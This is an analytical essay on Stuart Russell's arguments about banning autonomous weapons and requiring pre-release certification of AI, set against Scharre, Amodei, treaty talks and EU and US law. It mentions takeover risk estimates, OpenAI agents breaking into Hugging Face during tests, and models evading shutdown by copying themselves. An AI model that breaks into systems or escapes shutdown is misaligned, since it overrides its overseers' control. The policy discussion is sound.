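Russell's main concern is autonomous anti-personnel weapons, which can locate, select and attack people without human intervention. He told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that AI researchers see "no good case" for them. Autonomous submarines and fighter aircraft raise other questions, such as accidental escalation, and a submarine is a poor weapon of mass destruction because few civilians are underwater. In this evidence he distinguished weapons by what they attack and did not set a minimum weight or explosive charge.

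The ban would apply to hardware. Russell considers it futile to contain the software, much of which is already public. He accepts that a group such as Islamic State could convert a few civilian drones into autonomous weapons, though human pilots would do the job better at that scale. He wants to prevent mass production, which he thinks would be hard to hide from inspectors like those who enforce the ban on chemical weapons.

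The committee's chair raised the obvious difficulty, that a piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their code. A factory could show inspectors the first and turn its whole stock into the second with an update. Russell proposed two limits on piloted weapons in response:

- An air gap, or physical separation, between the onboard computer and the circuit that fires the weapon, so that no change of software could let the computer fire.
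- A number of piloting stations in proportion to the number of weapons, since a stock of 100,000 drones with 50 stations is plainly not meant for pilots.

The air gap is the better idea, because building or faking stations is easier than fitting a new firing circuit in every drone. But a drone with an air gap cannot attack once the enemy jams its radio link, and jamming is one of the main reasons armies want drones to have autonomy.

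Governments have also disagreed about what counts as autonomous. Britain reserved the word for machines that can accept "higher-level intent" from people, so in Russell's view it was renouncing weapons that may never exist. He mocked a similarly demanding definition in Scientific American, saying that such a weapon would have to get up one day and decide on its own to attack Russia. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch notes in the same article that disarmament negotiators often settle the definition last.

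### Scharre's objections

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called the film effective propaganda but a failure as an argument. He granted that the technology exists but disputed four further assumptions, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence works, that governments cannot keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can mount large coordinated attacks.

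Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark answered Scharre in IEEE Spectrum in January 2018. They still found it plausible that these weapons could scale up to mass destruction. They thought his doubts about a ban ignored the record of earlier bans, and that expecting an unregulated arms race to make people safer was wishful thinking. Scharre's last reply, which CNAS (2018) excerpts, attributes the disagreement to politics and the way institutions react as much as to engineering.

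Scharre lists jamming, microwaves, nets, bullets and chicken wire as defences. If these cut the drones' success rate from one in five to one in a thousand, the 2,000 deaths in the table would fall to 10. But defenders would need this protection wherever people gather, because an attacker can choose the place. Nicholas Weaver, writing in Lawfare, calls defence against small drones a hard research problem that governments should start on at once, partly because police cannot carry secret military equipment in their cars.

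The doubts about terrorists look weaker. Russell points out that about 100 million AK-47s are in non-government hands. Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, himself observed that several non-state groups had launched saturation attacks with drones within a few weeks. That leaves the first assumption, on which the rest of the film depends. Russell does not believe terrorists could build millions of drones in secret, so someone else would have to make them first. He expects states and companies to do so unless a treaty stops them. Scharre doubts that governments would want them as weapons of mass destruction.

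Another objection is that machines could spare civilians by aiming more precisely than frightened soldiers do. The United States has maintained that autonomous weapons have already helped to prevent civilian deaths. Russell told the Lords that this "remains to be seen", and that piloted drones had killed more bystanders than people once believed. Researchers have used barely visible markings to make software mistake a plastic turtle for a rifle, and an enemy could paint lampposts so that a weapon takes them for tanks. Russell also doubts that anyone could test in a laboratory how well a machine judges whether an attack is necessary and its harm to civilians proportionate, because both depend so much on the wider military situation.

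These are fair doubts, but some may fade as the technology improves. The scaling argument doesn't depend on them. A drone that never hits the wrong person is also a better tool for someone who wants to kill everyone of a certain ethnicity, and greater precision helps civilians only when the attacker wants to spare them.

### Libya, Ukraine and the problem of proof

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that a Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, had hunted down people in Libya the year before. The panel said the weapon could attack without a data link to its operator, but did not establish that it had killed anyone in that mode. At the Geneva talks in May 2023, Turkey's ambassador denied that the Kargu had ever been autonomous, or that anyone had claimed it was. Russell told the Lords that he had saved the original advertisements, in which the maker promised autonomous hits on human targets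 using face recognition. The advertisements contradict the ambassador's denial that anyone had claimed the drone was autonomous, but they do not show what happened in Libya.

The war in Ukraine has made small attack drones common, but people fly most of them or approve their attacks. Al Jazeera reported in May 2026 that humans remained in control. In June, a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told New Scientist that ten fully autonomous drones had killed "a couple" of Russian soldiers two years earlier. In August, the New York Times reported that a Russian drone guided entirely by AI had killed three Ukrainians. Neither account of an autonomous attack has been proven. An autonomous attack can look just like a piloted one from the outside, and inspectors would face the same difficulty in a factory.

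*Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, treats the deployment of autonomous weapons in Ukraine as fact. It also links military AI to civilian harm in Iran and Gaza, but military AI is a broader category that includes software that suggests targets to people. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (November 2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, cites activists who said that drones that strike independently had been used in a few select instances but not widely rolled out.

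Russell was right in 2021 that these weapons were close to use, but the film's massacres have not happened. In 2023 he acknowledged that progress had been slower than most AI researchers expected, and attributed this to policymakers' fear of breaking the laws of war and talented researchers' reluctance to work on machines that decide to kill. The slow pace fits Scharre's later description, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, of armies automating one task at a time. It doesn't refute the scaling argument, because nobody is yet known to have mass-produced the small anti-personnel weapons that argument concerns.

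### The treaty talks to November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the convention in Geneva since 2014. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, but its resolutions on the subject are not binding. In December 2023 it backed one by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states supported another in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

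The convention's expert group made some progress before its mandate ended. It adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's later remarks to delegates. The report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target with force, without intervention by its operator. This is close to the definition Russell uses and does not require human-like intelligence. The group also agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but did not decide whether it should be a treaty.

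That question went to the convention's review conference in November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, but whether it will be legally binding is still undecided. Tegmark, Russell's co-author in the dispute with Scharre, complained that states had agreed to just talk for a 14th year.

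Some observers now want a separate process outside the convention, where no single state would have a veto. States negotiated the landmine treaty that way, and neither the United States nor Russia has joined it. The absence of the big arms producers would matter a great deal for the ban Russell proposes, because it would work by stopping mass production.

*Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, Robert Trager's reply to Russell's 2022 essay, suggests non-proliferation instead. Major powers would keep a technology they will not give up, and cooperate to stop it from spreading. That might be easier to agree on, and it addresses the threat from terrorists and rogue states, which worries Russell most. But it would allow the large-scale manufacture he wants to prevent, and states would have to guard their stocks of cheap drones far better than they have guarded their rifles.

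## Regulation, from the 2021 lectures to the call for certification

When *Human Compatible* came out in 2019, Russell wanted a ban on autonomous weapons but proposed no rule for AI in general. He wrote in the book that a law requiring AI to be safe and controllable would achieve nothing yet, because nobody had defined those words precisely and engineers had no accepted way to meet the requirement. He imagined that rules would come later, once researchers had shown that his approach worked.

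Around the time of the Reith Lectures, he also argued against treating AI as a contest between countries. In the BBC's *Nine Things You Should Know About AI*, he called it "a huge mistake" for presidents to talk of ruling the world with AI. He compared fighting over general-purpose AI to arguing over who has more digital copies of a newspaper, because one country's copy of a program takes nothing away from another's.

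### From a pause to a prohibition

By 2023 Russell supported action before the theory was ready. In March he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for laboratories to pause "for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. No leading laboratory did. In May he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no specific demands, which may be why heads of AI companies signed it too.

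Russell was much more specific in his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that July, which his centre published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). He drew on the regulation of nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches, which he had heard were subject to far more rules than AI. Regulated products "must demonstrably meet specified safety criteria before" they "can be deployed or sold", and the provider has to show that they do. He added, "If that's not possible, so be it." He also asked for licences for providers, a register of systems and perhaps of large training runs, a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine, and immediate withdrawal of systems that behave unacceptably.

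In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a Senate forum in December, he argued mainly that developers should have to prove that a system will not cross certain "red lines", such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information or defaming real people.

In October 2025 Russell signed another Future of Life Institute statement, according to *The Professor's Paradox* (2025). The signatories called for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. They wanted the prohibition to last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Russell said at the time that this was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. That description fits the scientific condition but not the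 requirement for public buy-in, since people could refuse a machine that every expert thought safe.

By February 2026 Russell was calling AI development a race himself, though he had not changed his mind about whether such a race makes sense. He told AFP that the heads of technology companies were in an "arms race" that could wipe out humanity, and he called on governments to put the brakes on it (Forster, 2026, *AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*).

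### Certification instead of a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Under his plan, independent evaluators would work inside the AI companies, leading companies in democratic countries would adopt common standards, and governments would then try to bring authoritarian states into a wider agreement. He compared the plan to the safety car in Formula 1, which makes every driver slow down in dangerous conditions without stopping the race. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him.

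Russell objected within days in a Guardian article, which InternetUA summarizes. He wants pre-market certification, a rule that nobody may release a system until an authority accepts evidence that it is safe. A new airliner enters service only after it passes its tests and a government certifies it as airworthy, and if that takes more than a year, the airlines wait. A slowdown, he argues, would be like Boeing bringing out a new aircraft every year and hoping that this left enough time to finish the tests. He repeated his demand for certification in his October interview about the model OpenAI had scrapped.

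Suppose companies release a new model every six months, a slowdown stretches this to twelve, and making the next model safe would take thirty. The slowdown gives safety researchers twice as long, but the model still comes out unsafe. A certification requirement would delay its release for thirty months, or permanently if nobody works out how to make it safe.

Russell and Amodei are closer than their metaphors suggest. Russell pointed out that Amodei also wants models above a given level of capability to have certificates. They seem to differ over what should happen if no company can earn one. Amodei stresses that pacing does not mean an end to training or technical progress. Russell thinks humanity is entitled to stop the technology if it becomes unacceptably dangerous, whatever investors have spent. If no company can meet the standard, his certification amounts to the 2025 prohibition.

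The aircraft comparison is weak on testing, and Russell's proposal would have to address this. A prototype airliner mostly endangers its test pilots, but the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. Registering large training runs, as he proposes, would help if the regulator could also inspect them. Certifiers can also fail. American regulators left much of the checking of the Boeing 737 Max to Boeing and certified the aircraft, and two of them later crashed, killing 346 people.

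Others now make similar demands. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, wants an approval system like the US Food and Drug Administration's for medicines (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). A former safety lead at OpenAI wants companies to be regulated like nuclear power plants (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

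### One in 100 million

Russell puts the acceptable risk of losing control of a superintelligent system at about 1 in 100 million a year, according to InternetUA. He contrasts this with the risk of 1 in 10 or 1 in 5 that he says some heads of AI companies expect. Musk has given a figure between 10% and 20% several times. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going very badly, which could include outcomes short of extinction.

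Russell's limit is for a single year, while the executives' figures usually cover the whole future or have no stated period. Comparing them requires choosing a period and spreading the risk over it, which this table does evenly.

| Total risk | Spread over | Risk per year | Multiple of Russell's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 years | 0.105% | 105,000 |
| 1 in 5 | 100 years | 0.22% | 220,000 |
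| 1 in 10 | 10 years | 1.05% | 1 million |
| 1 in 5 | 10 years | 2.2% | 2.2 million |

So the industry would meet Russell's standard only if the lower estimate, spread over a century, were about 100,000 times too high. With about 8 billion people alive, an annual extinction risk at his limit means 80 expected deaths a year, while a risk of 1.05% means 84 million.

People who work on AI safety name figures at least as high. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10% (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Geoffrey Irving gives about 50%, without a time frame, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next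 year at about 10%*). His figure is not comparable with the others because a takeover need not kill everyone.

All these numbers are personal judgements. There are no past cases to count, so each person weighs arguments about how capable AI will become, how it will behave and whether anyone could stop it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to advise a new AI safety institute partly because he does not know how worried to be (Gowers, 2026, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*). Estimates can differ enormously even when a machine's builders understand it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100 (Price, 2023, *Big Bang, Low Bar*). Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

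Russell's own figure, a risk of 1 in 100 million a year, is a standard, so it can be set without estimating anything. It is roughly the yearly chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs. But a regulator would still have to decide whether a system met the standard, and could not settle that by watching the system. To be 95% confident that the risk is below that level, observers would need about 300 million years without a disaster.

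Aircraft makers have a smaller version of this problem, since they cannot fly a prototype for a billion hours either. They test the parts separately and calculate how often several would fail together, which works because they know how the parts interact. Nobody knows how the parts of a large neural network interact. Taken literally, Russell's limit therefore rules out any system whose safety rests on tests alone. It allows only systems whose designers can prove how they will behave, which is the kind of AI he has been trying to build.

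### Open-weight models and locks in chips

Certification relies on a company controlling its product after release. A company doesn't have that control over an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and alter the model's trained parameters. In November 2026 Russell told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that within a year such models could be powerful enough to pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people. Users could remove the safeguards and get help making biological weapons, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026).

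In his December 2023 statement, Russell wanted every copy of an open model to register itself and to contain code that would let a regulator shut it down. Anyone with the files can look for that code and delete it. He now suggests that manufacturers build into the chips a lock that users cannot remove. His proposed ban on autonomous weapons targets hardware for the same reason.

Digital signatures are one way to build such a lock. After approving a model, a regulator would compute its fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one parameter, and sign it with a secret key. Each chip would check the signature and run only models with a valid one. Removing the safeguards would change the fingerprint, so the altered copy would not run.

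The lock might fail in several ways. A chip can detect only the arithmetic it performs, and the multiplications in a language model look much like those in a weather forecast, so a user could disguise the model as another program. The chip could instead block every unsigned program, but then whoever held the key would control all computing. Chips already sold have no lock, and a country that makes its own chips could leave it out. If someone stole the key or found a flaw in the circuit, the lock would be hard to repair because it is designed to be impossible to remove.

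The lock also conflicts with the reason many people use open-weight models, which is to adapt them. Small developers face a long queue if each adaptation needs a new signature, but if the regulator lets people adapt models freely, some will remove the safeguards. The lock looks most practical for the big chips in data centres, which few companies make and which are easier to inspect than laptops. A lock limited to those chips would do little about a dangerous model small enough to run at home.

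Russell also told ERR that AI agents need a universal shutdown mechanism, though he expects it to be hard to build. It would use a cryptographic code that a dangerous model could not decipher or disable, and could not escape by copying itself. Copying is the hardest of these to prevent, because a copy on a machine without the mechanism would never receive the order to stop.

### Can anyone meet the standard, and who would gain?

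Russell concedes much of the case against him. He told the senators that nobody knows how to write a safety criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. He also thought little of existing methods for making language models safe. Comparing them with nuclear power, he said they "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

Russell proposes red lines as a way around this. He describes them as necessary conditions for safety that a harmful system might still satisfy. It is easy to recognise that a system has broken into another company's computers, but very hard to prove beforehand that it never will, because that means predicting a neural network's behaviour in every situation it might meet. The red lines are therefore a workable basis today for taking systems off the market, but much less so for allowing them on. Russell argues that solving this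 problem is up to the developer.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI laboratories petitioned for a slower pace. Critics suspected regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to keep out competitors (The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down*, 2026). The same suspicion applies to licences. Russell told the Senate that an American restaurant needs about ten permits, and that about 50,000 new restaurants open every year anyway. So licences need not be onerous, but evidence that an AI system will never cross a red line would cost far more than a food hygiene certificate. If that evidence cost $10 million, it would add 1% to the budget of a laboratory spending $1 billion on a model and triple the budget of one spending $5 million. Regulators could exempt small models, as long as those models stay harmless.

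The rivalry with China is the main political obstacle. President Trump has called fears of catastrophe fake and said that legal limits would help China, according to InternetUA. Russell answered this kind of argument in 2023 by saying that every state wants AI to remain under human control, so agreement should be possible, as it was on nuclear safety and ozone-depleting chemicals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the difficulty, which is that each competitor may gain by racing whatever the others do.

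Whether a government gains by racing depends on how dangerous it thinks racing is. Suppose it values winning at 10 points and a disaster at minus 1,000. If racing adds half a percentage point to the chance of disaster, the expected loss is 5 points, and racing is worthwhile. If it adds two percentage points, the expected loss is 20, and the government does better to stop even if its rival carries on. Russell's hope of agreement therefore depends on persuading governments that the danger is real, as well as on good diplomacy. The talks on autonomous weapons are a discouraging precedent, though the participants in those talks expect to control what they build.

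### Where the burden of proof lies

Many people think the danger is speculative. The science writer Philip Ball calls extinction by AI a story that the industry has imposed (Ball, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*). Dan Bogdanov, who directs information security research at the Estonian company Cybernetica, considers talk of rogue AI a smokescreen for ordinary cyber and economic risks (ERR's *Dan Bogdanov*, 2026). Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as a separate species (Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*). Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill others.

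Whether a story is true doesn't depend on who tells it, and Russell, an academic, was telling this one in 2014. The philosopher Huw Price's more general reply is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Wrongly dismissing the danger of extinction would do far more harm than wrongly worrying about it, so Price places the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss it.

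Price suggests commercial aviation as a very rough benchmark. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is around 1 in 10 million per flight, and he would not accept a higher risk for a technology that threatens the species. One objection he considers is that the probabilities are not objective. He replies that neither are many others that people have to act on, including those the *Challenger* engineers had. Another is that a big enough imagined disaster, however unlikely, would justify forbidding almost anything. Price grants this but thinks it irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny.

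Here his argument relies on the same personal judgements as Russell's comparison, but it holds even if they are far off. If the experts who say 10% are exaggerating by a factor of 1,000, the risk is still 1 in 10,000, well above Price's threshold. A sceptic has to show that the experts are wrong by much more than that, not just call their fears speculative.

But Price's principle is only a reason to take the risk seriously. It does not show that certification is better than a slowdown or more research. Russell himself valued the benefits of general-purpose AI at about $14 quadrillion, and delaying them harms people, such as the sick whom a delayed system would have cured. A regulator who counts only disasters will overlook that harm. Russell's limit makes sense if the alternative is extinction and the benefits can wait a few years, but it is harder to defend if the delay is indefinite.

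### What the law requires

The European Union has come closest to giving a regulator the powers Russell wants. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the risks and notify the Commission, but they can release a model without waiting for approval, and it stays on the market unless the Commission acts. Russell would instead keep it off the market until the provider had shown it was safe. The EU's AI Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover an incident like the Hugging Face break-in.

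California's SB 53, which legislators passed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage serious risks and to report certain incidents, but it does not require approval. Amodei has defended starting with transparency so that the evidence can guide stricter laws later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that this light law came nearly three years after ChatGPT, while Amodei expects powerful AI within one or two years.

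Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill in the US Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it proved to a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

Britain's proposal is at an earlier stage. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, sets out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The independent checks could develop into certification, but the announced plan does not require AI systems to pass them before release.
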